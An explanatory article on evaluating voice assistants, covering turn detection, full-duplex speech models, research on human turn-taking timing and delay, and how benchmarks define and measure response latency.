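# Response latency and full-duplex speech in the evaluation of voice assistants

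## How voice assistants converse and what a transcript leaves out

A voice assistant is a program that people talk to and that answers aloud. Restaurants use them to take bookings, clinics to handle patients' calls, and language apps to let learners practise. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, in conversation or by dictation.

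Most evaluations of these assistants grade a transcript, the written record of who said what. A plain transcript is enough to check whether the assistant gave the right opening hours, but it doesn't record when each party spoke, so it can't show whether the assistant left the caller waiting or spoke over them.

### Turns, gaps and overlap

People take turns in conversation. A turn is one party's stretch of talk, up to the point where the other takes over. Silence between turns is a gap, and silence within a turn, as when a speaker hunts for a name or works out how to go on, is a pause. The two sound the same while they last, and only what comes next shows which it was, so a listener who waits to be certain answers late. People avoid this by predicting the end of a turn from the grammar, the melody of the voice and the meaning of the sentence so far. In *How we built a realtime system for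 responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) say that the handover between human speakers usually takes a fraction of a second.

Some overlapping speech is an interruption, in which the second speaker wants the turn, perhaps to correct a date before the first speaker builds on it. Some is a backchannel, a short sign of listening such as "mm-hmm" that does not ask for the turn. The first speaker should stop for an interruption but continue through a backchannel. The words alone are often not enough to distinguish the two. "Yeah" murmured during someone's story is a backchannel, but "yeah" said loudly at the start of "yeah, but I already paid" opens an interruption. A microphone also picks up coughs, traffic and remarks to other people in the room, which need no answer.

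Engineers call a voice assistant half-duplex if it can either listen or speak, but not both at once, like a walkie-talkie. A full-duplex assistant can listen while it speaks, just as a telephone line carries speech both ways at once. People listen while they speak without trying, which is why someone giving directions stops when the other person says "wait".

### The cascaded system

The cascaded system, the oldest of the three main designs, chains separate programs. Speech recognition turns the user's audio into text, a text model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI notes that this design first let people talk to its most capable models. A developer who already has a working text assistant can keep it and add speech recognition and synthesis.

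Each handoff between components adds delay, and the first also loses information because speech recognition passes on words but drops tone and pacing. A weary "fine" and a delighted "fine" reach the text model as the same word.

A fourth component, the turn detector, decides when the user has finished, usually by timing a silence. The text model starts only after that decision. Uberti and Malkani point out that deciding too early cuts the user off, while deciding too late makes the assistant sluggish. If the detector ends the turn after half a second of silence, a caller who pauses for 0.7 seconds to find the next digits of a card number is cut off partway through. Raising the threshold to one second lets that caller finish, but every reply in the call then starts at least a second after the user stops speaking, including the reply to a plain "yes".

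Some detectors use more than silence. Microsoft's documentation for its Voice Live service describes two kinds, one that works from audio volume and one that classifies the words the user has spoken so far. The word-based kind can keep waiting after "my number is" because the sentence is unfinished, while a volume-based detector registers only the pause. The word-based detector is still a separate program, though, and Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, point out that such external modules add delay and that developers do not train them jointly with the language model whose replies they trigger.

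### Speech-to-speech models that take turns

Some assistants, such as ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, replace the chain with a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio. Because the model doesn't first reduce the voice to text, it can respond to how a person said something, and it answers sooner than a chain of three models.

Many speech-to-speech models still take turns. Advanced Voice Mode kept the turn detector, and OpenAI concedes that the detector could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn, so the assistant interrupted at odd moments. This design is still in use. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* shows the speech-to-speech model gpt-realtime-2.1 running with a word-based turn detector.

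Between detector decisions, a turn-based model is strictly half-duplex. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) describes the model's perception as frozen while it generates, so nothing new reaches it until it finishes or is interrupted. The interruption comes from a separate component that monitors the microphone while the assistant's audio plays. When this component detects speech, the system cuts the playback and opens a new user turn. This can make users feel heard, but a component that goes by volume alone will treat "stop", "mm-hmm" and a cough alike, and the model that could tell them apart was not receiving audio when they happened.

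### Full-duplex models

Full-duplex models make that judgement themselves. The idea predates the commercial products of 2026. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, was the first open-source dialogue system of its kind to take in and produce speech in real time, according to *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025). It handles the user's audio and its own as two parallel streams and, according to *WavChat* (2024), does not explicitly model speaker turns. Moshi also predicts the text of its own speech, a technique Kyutai named "Inner Monologue", which improves the language of what it says. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that Moshi has 7 billion parameters and runs at 12.5 frames a second, or one every 80 milliseconds, with a delay in practice of about 200 milliseconds.

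Full-duplex speech is difficult for language models because they extend a single sequence of tokens, small units of text or sound, by predicting the next one. That sequence has no natural place for another person's speech that arrives while the model is producing its own.

In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published an approach that divides time into 200-millisecond slices, which it calls micro-turns. The microphone records one slice of the user's audio, and the system adds it to a sequence. The company's interaction model then generates 200 milliseconds of speech or silence, which is added to the same sequence directly after the input. While the loudspeaker plays this output, the microphone records the next slice. Goedecke, a commentator on AI, explains that the model still alternates between reading and writing, though too quickly for anyone in the conversation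 to notice, and that it mostly writes silence while the user is talking.

Suppose a user says "stop" while the assistant is reading out a list of opening hours. The word lasts perhaps 0.4 seconds, so it spans two or three slices. The first may hold only a hiss, which could begin many words, so the model may reasonably keep reading. By the next slice or two the word is clear, and the model outputs silence. The sequence now contains the words the assistant was saying when the user interrupted, how far it ran on, and the silence that followed, all of which the model can use to decide what to do next. A turn-based model would have received "stop" on its own, as a new message.

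Lu and colleagues object that interleaving the two streams effectively doubles the length of the sequence and fills it with silence. For ten seconds of user speech, a turn-based model stores fifty slices of audio, while an interleaved model stores a hundred, and nearly all of the extra fifty are silent. An interleaved model must also have each slice of sound ready by the time the previous one ends. Thinking Machines Lab's preview model has 276 billion parameters, of which only 12 billion are active at a time, and the lab says its larger models are currently too slow to serve this way.

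Moshi takes another approach, which Lu and colleagues call channel fusion. At each time step, the system merges the user's stream with the model's own before the language model processes either, which keeps the sequence short. To see what fusion gives up, Lu and colleagues extended one text model in two ways, once with fusion and once with the user's audio in a separate memory that the model reads from as it generates. Both versions went through the same training stages, with special markers for waiting and being interrupted, so they learned to predict silence much as they learned to predict words. The fused version answered spoken questions better. When it failed to stop in time for an interruption, though, the user's words mixed into the context from which it was still generating, and its speech became incoherent. The version with separate memory largely avoided this. Full-duplex models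 can therefore fail in different ways when speech overlaps, and failing to stop is the simplest.

OpenAI brought the design to a mass product in July 2026 with GPT-Live, which people strongly preferred to Advanced Voice Mode in the company's own tests. Uberti and Malkani report that GPT-Live has no turn detector in its audio path. The voice model receives and outputs audio continuously "instead of waiting for a clearly defined turn to end" (OpenAI, *GPT-Live System Card*, 2026). OpenAI gives no slice length, saying only that the model decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

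A good deal of engineering goes into keeping that stream unbroken. A turn-based system can tolerate slightly late audio, but in a live stream a late frame leaves an audible gap. The GPT-Live engineers put audio on its own path, so a slow database lookup delays only its own result. When packets are late, the network layer can stretch the sound slightly and then speed it up to catch up.

Long calls pose a separate problem because the record of the conversation keeps growing. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* says that once the record passes 90% of its 128,000-token limit, the system starts a replacement copy of the model and moves the call to it. The replacement gets the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, some of it summarized. Uberti and Malkani say the switch causes no break in the sound. Details from early in the call can still be lost, and a test call of a few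 minutes is too short to trigger the switch.

### Delegation

A voice model that must produce sound several times a second cannot pause for twenty seconds to reason. Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI therefore both have the voice model send hard requests to a slower background model and keep talking while that model works. In ChatGPT, the background model was GPT-5.5 at launch. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes an API that lets developers choose another, such as GPT-6 Astra or a model from a different company.

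OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* uses an appointment line as an example. When a caller asks what is free on Friday, GPT-Live delegates the question to a background model. That model requests a calendar check, the business's own software runs it and returns the open slots, and GPT-Live talks the caller through them. While waiting, the caller can add a detail or change the day. To shorten the wait, OpenAI sets up the background model and loads the opening context into it when the call begins. Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice model can cover a short delay by talking but cannot hide an arbitrarily long one.

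Speech and background work run separately, and OpenAI warns in its developer guide that interrupting the speech does not stop the background work. If a caller says "no, leave it", the assistant may stop talking but still make the booking, unless the application cancels it. OpenAI also notes that a finished result from the background model does not mean that the user heard the answer. Someone grading the system from its logs could therefore credit the assistant with a correct answer that it never spoke.

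Delegation also brings back the loss of information that occurs when speech is reduced to text. GPT-Live receives the call audio, but by default it does not pass it to the background model. Developers who run their own background model have to build its request from transcripts, which can contain mistakes. OpenAI's migration guide gives examples of decisions that need the sound itself, such as recognising a voicemail beep or telling a recorded greeting from a live person by its timing. If a caller hesitates before saying yes, a full-duplex assistant may detect the hesitation, but the model that acts on the answer may receive only the word "yes".

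### One exchange, three timings

In an invented exchange, a user says, "Can you move my dentist appointment to Friday? Any time after lunch is fine." The assistant answers, "Friday at two is free. Shall I book it?" The user's speech takes four seconds, with a 0.2-second pause after "Friday". The three versions below differ only in when the assistant starts speaking, so a transcript of the words would be the same for all of them.

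| Version | User speaks | Assistant starts | Response latency | Both speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.0 to 4.0 s | 4.3 s | 0.3 s | none |
| Late | 0.0 to 4.0 s | 7.0 s | 3.0 s | none |
| Talking over | 0.0 to 4.0 s | 2.6 s | −1.4 s | 1.4 s |

Response latency is the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the assistant's reply. In the first version, it is about as long as a quick human receptionist would take. In the second, it is three seconds, long enough for the user to wonder whether the line has dropped. In the third, the assistant mistakes the pause after "Friday" for the end of the turn and is already talking when the user says "any time after lunch is fine".

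A grader who reads only the transcript gives all three versions the same mark. For the third version, that mark is wrong even on content. The assistant chose to offer two o'clock before the user mentioned lunch, so the offer met the user's condition by luck, but in the transcript it looks like a response to that condition.

The third version also has no single correct transcript. One transcript puts the user's whole request first and the assistant's answer after it, which makes it indistinguishable from a transcript of the first version. Another follows the order in which the speakers started talking, so the user asks for Friday, the assistant offers two o'clock, and the user says that any time after lunch is fine. This transcript is also faithful to the audio, but it reads as though the user had accepted the offer, and a background model that received it might book the slot.

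Uberti and Malkani explain that ChatGPT's display of the conversation, and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems, still need separate messages from the user and the assistant, although the full-duplex voice model doesn't produce them. A server therefore uses partial transcripts and timing to work out whose turn it is. It keeps the newest message provisional, and the text, the timing and even the speaker can change as more speech comes in. Once one speaker has held the turn for long enough, the server makes the message final.

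OpenAI's rules for transcribing overlapping speech make sense for someone reading back a chat, but each can remove events that a timing test needs to count. When the assistant says "mm hmm" while the user is talking, that need not become a separate message, though a substantial remark often should. If the user speaks in the middle of an assistant's answer, the display favours keeping the answer whole. The server also has to choose how long to wait before deciding where a message ends. If it decides too early, the history breaks into fragments, but waiting longer delays every feature that depends on the history. OpenAI therefore keeps a quick version for the screen, which may change, and a settled version for its records. Two people studying the same call from different versions could count different numbers of turns.

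Outside developers have to make the same decisions themselves. GPT-Live-1 can optionally report turn boundaries, according to OpenAI's announcement of the developer version, but the application receives each speaker's transcript as timestamped fragments that don't mark completed turns, and OpenAI leaves it to the application to group them. In OpenAI's example, a caller is still explaining a change to a booking when the assistant says "Sure". OpenAI's guide recommends showing the "Sure" separately and continuing to add to the caller's message. This is reasonable, but another developer might do it differently.

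Some of the loss happens even earlier, in speech recognition. *The timing bottleneck* (2023) argues that standard processing erases overlapping speech that it could represent, and that cleaning up transcripts for text makes short conversational words harder to recognize, since they often overlap with someone else's speech. It also argues that labeling "mm-hmm" as a "backchannel", and interwoven talk as "overlap" or "noise", makes it easy to stop looking at what those sounds do. The term "backchannel" is too well established to avoid, but the warning is fair, since a test that treats backchannels only as things to ignore will not catch an assistant's failure to notice a doubtful "hmm".

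An audio recording keeps what the messages lose if it captures the two parties separately. For sessions that a developer has chosen to store, OpenAI supplies a stereo file with the user on the left channel and the assistant on the right. An evaluator can measure the 1.4 seconds of overlap in the third version directly from such a file. The evaluator can also estimate the overlap from the transcript fragments, which have start and end times in milliseconds, but OpenAI describes those times as approximate, and they do not show when the user's device played the sound.

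## How delay and overlap affect a conversation

A three-second wait or 1.4 seconds of talking over the user is easy to see on a recording. How much it matters depends on how people interpret it. Most of the evidence on that comes from conversations between people, where researchers have timed turns for half a century.

### How people time their turns

In 1974, Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described turn-taking as a small set of rules. A speaker can choose who talks next, for instance by asking that person a question, and should then stop. If the speaker chooses nobody, whoever starts first gets the turn, and if nobody starts, the speaker may carry on. They observed that one person usually talks at a time, overlaps are common but brief, and most changes of speaker come with little or no gap.

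Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, checked these claims against 348 telephone conversations in English, about 38 hours of talk. Both people spoke at once for 3.8% of the time. About 30% of the changes of speaker involved an overlap, and the median overlap lasted 205 milliseconds. The 1.4 seconds in the invented dentist call is almost seven times that median.

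Of 200 overlaps examined by hand, 73% contained a backchannel or a short word of agreement, such as "yeah", so an assistant that stopped for every overlap would often stop needlessly.

In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed replies in ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some spoken by many millions. Each language's average gap before a reply was within 250 milliseconds of the overall average. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives that overall average as 208 milliseconds and reports that Japanese speakers were the quickest, at about 7, and Danish speakers the slowest, at about 469. In all ten languages, people confirmed something faster than they denied it.

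Anyone using these numbers as a target for an assistant should know that the researchers timed answers to yes/no questions, which come faster than answers to questions such as "who" or "why", and counted a nod or an audible breath as the start of an answer. A test that waits for the first word would record longer gaps. Levinson and Torreira list other studies of English with averages between 410 and 480 milliseconds, compared with 236 in the ten-language study. *Human turn-taking development* cites a 24-language study with an average of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 milliseconds for 62 questions and answers in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, though it urges caution about attributing the difference to culture. Two hundred milliseconds is a fair typical figure, but averages vary widely between studies.

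The gap between turns is too short for a person to think of something to say. According to Levinson and Torreira, people need about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture, and about 1.5 seconds to start describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball. They conclude that people begin planning an answer while still listening, and predict the end of the turn so that they can reply on time. In a quiz experiment they describe, researchers recorded people's brain activity during questions whose answer became clear either early or only near the end. Activity associated with speech production began within half a second of the answer becoming clear, sometimes a second or more before the question finished.

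People usually reply sooner than they could if they waited for silence and then reacted to it. Levinson and Torreira calculate that a reply made that way would start about 550 milliseconds after the end of the turn. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silences of up to 180 milliseconds, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise that the speaker has stopped, and choosing between two prepared responses takes another 350. In the recordings they review, 70 to 82% of changes of speaker happen within 500 milliseconds. An assistant whose turn detector waits for half a second of silence is therefore already slower than most human speakers before it begins to form a reply.

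Critics of the 1974 account object that people rarely change speakers with no gap or overlap. Fewer than 1% of changes come within 10 milliseconds of a perfect handover, and about 40% involve some overlap. Levinson and Torreira reply that 10 milliseconds is an unrealistic standard, because people do not perceive a gap or an overlap shorter than about 120 milliseconds. The reply is persuasive. The case that listeners predict the end of a turn also does not require perfect handovers, because it rests only on answers that come too fast for someone who waited for silence.

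### What a late answer suggests

Because quick answers are normal, people read meaning into slow ones. Levinson and Torreira reproduce a phone call in which the caller asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, hears about two seconds of silence, and then answers his own question with "Probably not."

*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) found that, in recorded conversations, an unqualified acceptance becomes less likely once the gap before a reply passes 300 milliseconds. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome replies.

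A delay before an answer can make a speaker seem unwilling even when the answer is yes. Kohtz and Niebuhr (2017), in *How Long is Too Long?*, played 28 German listeners a request, a pause and an answer agreeing to the request. The longer the pause, the less willing the listeners thought the speaker was, particularly above 600 milliseconds, which matched earlier results for American English. Their judgements also depended on whether the pause contained silence, breathing or café noise. *Slow Lies* reports a similar effect on perceived sincerity and warns that an innocent suspect who answers slowly may seem guilty.

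PsyPost's *How fast you respond to someone during conversation* (2022) describes work by Emma Templeton and her team in which even outside listeners took faster replies as a sign of stronger social connection. However, people rating someone else's conversation have no stake in it, so their ratings show how a delay is interpreted but leave open whether it would change what a caller does next.

### Delay on the line

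Telephone engineers dealt with delay in conversation long before voice assistants existed. Their usual reference is Recommendation G.114, *One-way transmission time* (2003), published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, which lists it as still in force. According to G.114, if sound takes less than 150 milliseconds to travel from one person's mouth to the other's ear, most uses will feel as though there were no delay. Network planners should not exceed 400 milliseconds in one direction.

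The higher figure is a ceiling that gives operators room to build global networks, not a comfortable delay. The ITU notes that even delays below 100 milliseconds can impair some highly interactive tasks. Both figures cover only the time sound takes to travel, not the time a person or program takes to respond, so it is a mistake to cite 150 milliseconds as the standard for an assistant's response latency.

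A delay on the line adds to the gap a questioner hears twice, once as the question travels and once as the answer returns. The table shows this gap if the other person answers 200 milliseconds after the question arrives.

| One-way delay | Where the figure comes from | Gap the questioner hears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Talking face to face | 200 ms |
| 150 ms | ITU's level for most uses to feel immediate | 500 ms |
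| 260 ms | Travel time through a satellite at 36,000 km | 720 ms |
| 400 ms | ITU's planning limit | 1,000 ms |

On a satellite call, even a prompt answer arrives late enough to sound reluctant, and the person answering has no way of knowing this.

When a call is delayed, people tend to blame the other person rather than the connection. *Why are you so slow?* (Schoenenberg and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments, one that added delay to three-way calls and one that added it to calls between two strangers. Delays of up to 1,200 milliseconds did not affect how people rated call quality. At high delays, though, they rated the other people as less attentive and, in the two-person calls, as less extraverted and conscientious.

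The delay also changes the conversation because each party hears a different version of it. A caller starts talking during what sounds like a pause, but the words arrive after the other person has resumed, so each thinks the other interrupted. Schoenenberg and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment in which pairs of people matched pictures over a delayed line. Speakers needed more words to finish the task with a round-trip delay of 1.8 seconds than with 0.6 seconds or none.

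The finding on call quality is hard to reconcile with G.114, whose curve predicts falling satisfaction as delay grows. Much of the difference seems to come from the task and from what participants know. One earlier study found a clear drop in ratings, but its participants were trained and knew about the delay. In another, researchers offered a prize to the fastest pair on a number-checking task and recruited mostly pairs who knew each other well. These pairs rated the quality much lower than people in ordinary conversation did at the same delay. Friends know how quickly each other normally responds, so they are more likely to suspect the connection when a reply is slow.

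The ITU's *Effect of delays on telemeeting quality* (2016) recommends asking people how much effort it took to interrupt, or how attentive the other person was, since a question about overall quality may miss the effect of delay completely. It also warns that reading from a script masks delay in short conversations. Exchanging random numbers exposes delay but is unlike normal talk. Testers of voice assistants face the same choice of questions and tasks, and a comparison that uses scripted calls and a single quality score could easily miss any harm caused by a slow assistant.

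### Delay in an assistant's reply

Fewer studies vary only an assistant's timing. Of these, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a real voice assistant. In the study, 54 people, mostly students, talked to nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A cascaded system produced the replies, which started after about 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, a character did nothing, showed a loading icon with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see".

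People gave much lower speed ratings to characters that took longer to respond. Delay also lowered ratings of engagement, competence and willingness to talk again, though by much less. When people chose a favourite from the nine characters, 31 picked one with the shortest delay, 12 picked one with the middle delay and 11 picked one with the longest. When they chose their least favourite, 33 picked one with the longest delay.

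Without fillers, people noticed the difference between delays of 1.5 and 4 seconds, but it did not reliably change their other ratings. At 6.5 seconds, every rating was worse than at 1.5. The study had to correct for 36 comparisons, so it could have missed a small effect of the 4-second delay. It also tested no delay shorter than 1.5 seconds, so it cannot show whether people would notice or care about the difference between 0.3 seconds and one second, the range in which many current assistants compete.

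The thinking gestures and phrases made the character seem quicker at delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, but did not significantly improve engagement, competence or any other rating. Maslych and colleagues had asked whether the character was quick to start responding "meaningfully", so that people would not simply count "hmm" as an answer. After watching a video that showed all three kinds of filler, 35 of the 54 people still ranked this one first for future systems. On this evidence, fillers are worth having, but they make a delay seem shorter more than they improve the conversation. The same may be true of an assistant that chats while a background model works, although a remark that fits the request could work better than a stock phrase.

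An experiment with text suggests the opposite. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chat assistant that always waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting its answer. Half the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and half did advice tasks, such as weighing up a job offer. GPT-4o wrote the answers in every group, so a longer wait did not mean the model had done more thinking.

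People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the answers as less useful than the 9-second group did. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Fewer became frustrated or suspected a fault, and both reactions were more common at the longest waits. Trust ratings and the number of requests people made did not change.

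These differences are about a third of a point, but they should worry evaluators. If people rate identical work as more thoughtful when it arrives later, a rating of answer quality partly measures the wait. A company could improve its scores by slowing its product, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate delay raises ethical questions.

The two experiments do not really contradict each other, because their tasks, media and designs differ. Someone who wants advice on a career move may expect the assistant to think, whereas a hotel guest at reception expects an answer at once. A person waiting in a text chat can reread the task or plan the next request, but a caller can only wait in silence. Maslych and colleagues had each person try all three delays, which invites comparison, while Tan and colleagues gave each person only one. A company needs the first design to learn whether its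 users would switch to a quicker rival, but the second is better for learning how people judge the assistant they have.

Other studies change several factors at once. *Beyond Words* (2026) compares three voice assistants with different response styles, delays and voices. If people prefer one of them, the result cannot show how much of the preference came from its speed.

### Interruptions and time to think

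Response latency counts as a delay only if the user has finished speaking. Levinson and Torreira report that fluent adults need about 900 milliseconds to prepare a three-word phrase, even when they already know the words. Young children are slower in conversation, and five-year-olds take around a second to answer. An assistant that repeats its question after one second of silence would talk over many of them. Someone working out a sentence in a foreign language needs time before speaking and in the middle of a turn, and a quick reply can cut that time short.

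OpenAI reports that Speak, a company that makes a language tutor, found in early evaluations that GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think. Interruptions fell by almost 80% compared with earlier turn-based systems.

That is a large improvement, but it is hard to judge because the announcement doesn't include a definition of an interruption, the number of lessons Speak examined, or how long the older systems waited before replying. A turn-based tutor could also have reduced its interruptions by waiting longer. The stronger claim for a full-duplex tutor is that it can wait while a learner searches for a word and still answer promptly when the sentence is complete. Testing that claim requires the interruption rate and the response latency from the same lessons. The figure also doesn't measure whether the learners learned more, and it comes from a customer, through the company that sells the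 model.

Language learners' conversational timing also varies with their ability, so a single waiting time is unlikely to suit a beginner and an advanced student equally well. In *Reproducing Proficiency-Conditioned Dialogue Features with Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue Models*, Obi, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2026) trained a full-duplex model on interviews with language learners, with a separate version for each of three ability levels. The versions partly reproduced the differences between levels in the human learners' reaction times, response frequency and fluency.

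There is less evidence on backchannels. In *Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling* (2026), twenty people listened to pairs of recordings and chose the one with more natural timing. They preferred the new system's backchannels to those of PersonaPlex, an existing full-duplex model, 67.5% of the time. When the system scheduled whole turns in casual conversation, they chose it over a simple baseline only 53% of the time, no better than chance. In dramatic scenes with recorded actors, they chose it 64.3% of the time.

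So listeners can hear good timing, at least when the conversation is lively. A test of flat, routine exchanges may find no difference between two systems that would feel quite different in an argument. These listeners judged finished recordings, though, and a badly timed "mm-hmm" probably bothers the person trying to speak more than it bothers someone listening afterwards.

*RESPOND* (2026) lets users adjust the assistant's timing with two sliders, one for the intensity of backchannels and one for how aggressively the assistant takes the turn. In a pilot study, six people from the researchers' lab community talked to the system for 10 to 12 minutes, then adjusted the sliders to the setting they considered ideal. Six people are too few to show what most users want, but a larger study of this kind could measure how much preferences vary, which an average rating does not show.

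### Whether human norms apply to machines

A response time of 200 milliseconds is typical of people, but it is not necessarily the right target for an assistant. There is some support for applying human norms to machines. Maslych and colleagues found the same general pattern that studies of human conversation would predict, and they cite research in which waits of 4.5 to 5 seconds could come across as negative responses. They also report that users of text chatbots prefer a short delay to none because it seems more realistic. That preference also reflects a human norm, but it is a reason not to make assistants answer as fast as possible.

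Other findings suggest that people tolerate longer delays from a machine than from another person. Only about 27% of the participants whom Tan and colleagues assigned to a 2-second wait reported noticing any delay, although a caller on the phone took the same silence to mean "no". Participants who noticed a wait more often attributed it to processing than to reluctance. In the virtual-reality study, the best-liked characters took about 1.5 seconds to answer, which would be a conspicuous silence between people, yet 49 of the 54 participants felt that the characters understood them.

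The reasons timing matters between people apply only partly to voice assistants. Listeners have some basis for inferring reluctance when a person hesitates before agreeing to a favour, but an assistant that hesitates before confirming a booking may be waiting for a database. Callers who know this may forgive the wait, while others may conclude that the business is unhelpful, much as people on a delayed line blame each other.

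Users' reactions to delay probably depend more on their expectations than on any fixed threshold. *Wait for It* (2026) cites a study in which people searching the web on a phone tolerated about four times as much delay as people at a desktop computer, until the wait reached 7 to 10 seconds. Tan and colleagues cite work by Riemer and others showing that once people are used to a system's speed, an unusually fast or slow response can reduce their confidence in it. An assistant that answers most questions in half a second and a few in four seconds may therefore seem less reliable than one would expect from its average latency.

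## Measuring how long the assistant takes to reply

Anyone with a recording of both parties can measure response latency by marking where the user's speech ends and the assistant's begins. Published figures are harder to compare because some cover only part of that interval, some average it with other delays, and some stop timing at a word that doesn't answer the user. The same model can therefore appear in different tables with delays of 0.59, 0.82 and 0.90 seconds.

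### What the wait is made of

In a turn-based assistant, four delays add up to the wait:

response latency = end-of-turn detection + network + model time to first audio + playback

Detection time is mostly the silence that the turn detector requires before it ends the turn. The network term covers the trip to the server and back. The model takes time to produce its first audio, and the user's device buffers a little audio before playing it so that a late packet doesn't leave a gap.

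The figures below are invented, for an assistant that waits for 800 milliseconds of silence.

| Step | Delay | Time since the user stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the user's speech reaches the server | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| The detector waits for silence | 800 ms | 850 ms |
| The model produces its first audio | 500 ms | 1,350 ms |
| The audio travels back | 50 ms | 1,400 ms |
| The device fills its buffer and plays | 100 ms | 1,500 ms |

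More than half of the wait comes from the detector. The developer can save half a second by changing one setting, lowering the silence threshold from 800 to 300 milliseconds. Speeding up the model would save that much only if the model took no time at all.

A shorter wait before replying makes the assistant more likely to interrupt people who pause. Suppose the developer measures the longest pause in each of 1,000 recorded user turns. It exceeds 800 milliseconds in 30 turns, 500 milliseconds in 110, and 300 milliseconds in 240. These numbers are invented, but short pauses are more common than long ones in ordinary conversation.

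| Silence threshold | Response latency | Turns ended too early, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ms | 1.5 s | 30 |
| 500 ms | 1.2 s | 110 |
| 300 ms | 1.0 s | 240 |

Cutting the reply time by the first 300 milliseconds added 80 turns, and cutting it by another 200 added 130 more. A reader who looked only at the middle column would choose the last row.

When the detector decides too early that a caller has finished, the effect on the caller depends on the rest of the system. Suppose the silence threshold is 300 milliseconds and the reply is due 1,000 milliseconds after the caller stops talking. A caller who pauses for 600 milliseconds will start talking again before the reply plays. The system can cancel the reply in time, so that the caller never notices the mistake, or play it over the caller's next words. An evaluator should therefore report both the detector's errors and the interruptions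 that users hear, alongside the latency. Evaluators usually measure these with recorded clips that contain pauses, which the next section covers.

A better detector can improve the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Sesame's *TurnBench* compares detectors on human conversations with hand-marked turn endings. The leader, Kuroko, catches 98.3% of the endings in 619 milliseconds, with a false-positive rate of 6.5%. OpenYap Turn catches 97.8% in 298 milliseconds, with a false-positive rate of 7.7%. Neosapience's Nunchi v2 is faster still, at 254 milliseconds, and has a false-positive rate of 6.4%, but it catches only 95.9% of the endings. Missing an ending can be worse than detecting it slowly, since the user then waits in silence until a fallback is triggered.

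A full-duplex model has no separate detector or fixed threshold, so the largest delay in the example is no longer a step of its own. Network, computing and playback delays remain. The model must also still determine whether the user has finished, and if this takes long, the user waits just as they would with a detector. *TurnBench* (2026) points out that full-duplex models expose no direct turn-taking decisions, so a tester cannot separate this wait from the rest of the delay and can time only the whole interval.

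Slicing the audio also adds a small delay. In Thinking Machines Lab's design, when a user stops speaking partway through a 200-millisecond slice, the slice takes another 100 milliseconds on average to fill. The model then has to generate the next slice before the user hears anything. Thinking Machines Lab reports a latency of 0.40 seconds for its model, the length of two slices.

### Where the clock starts and stops

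A test that measures from when the detector fires to when the server starts sending audio would give the invented assistant a latency of 0.5 seconds. A recording made on the caller's phone would give 1.5 seconds. Both figures are correct, but only the second is the delay the caller experienced.

"Time to first audio" can cover only the model's own delay or most of the total wait for a reply. *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, defines it as the average number of seconds a model needs to generate its first token of audio. The average is taken over Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 reasoning questions read by synthetic voices, such as whether an argument is valid or how many fruits are in a list. Artificial Analysis doesn't state whether the count begins when the question ends or only after a turn detector has reacted, so its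 figure could be either. It also doesn't give the detector's settings or the region from which it runs the test.

*Full-Duplex-Bench*, a set of tests for full-duplex models, measures latency from the end of the user's speech to the start of the model's response, which is closer to what a caller experiences. This latency includes the time the system takes to decide that the user's turn is over. For this test, the benchmark's first version uses 119 clips (*An LLM Is All You Need*, 2026) from CANDOR, a collection of natural conversations (*TASTE2*, 2026).

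*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated caller who phones with customer-service problems. It measured response latency from the end of the caller's utterance, and stop latency (which it calls yield latency), the time the assistant takes to fall silent after an interruption. Its headline latency is the average of the two.

Averaging them produces a number that describes neither. These are the results for calls with noise, accents and interruptions:

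| Provider | Time to reply | Time to stop | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-Realtime-1.5) | 1.39 s | 0.42 s | 0.90 s |
| Google (Gemini Live 2.5) | 1.43 s | 0.86 s | 1.14 s |
| xAI (Grok) | 1.15 s | 1.15 s | 1.15 s |

xAI's model replied fastest and came last on the average. OpenAI's model owes its lead to how quickly it stops, and it also stopped or replied for nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" and aside, so its quick stopping was partly a failure to discriminate. On clean audio without interruptions, xAI's lead in replying was larger still, 1.05 seconds against OpenAI's 1.69.

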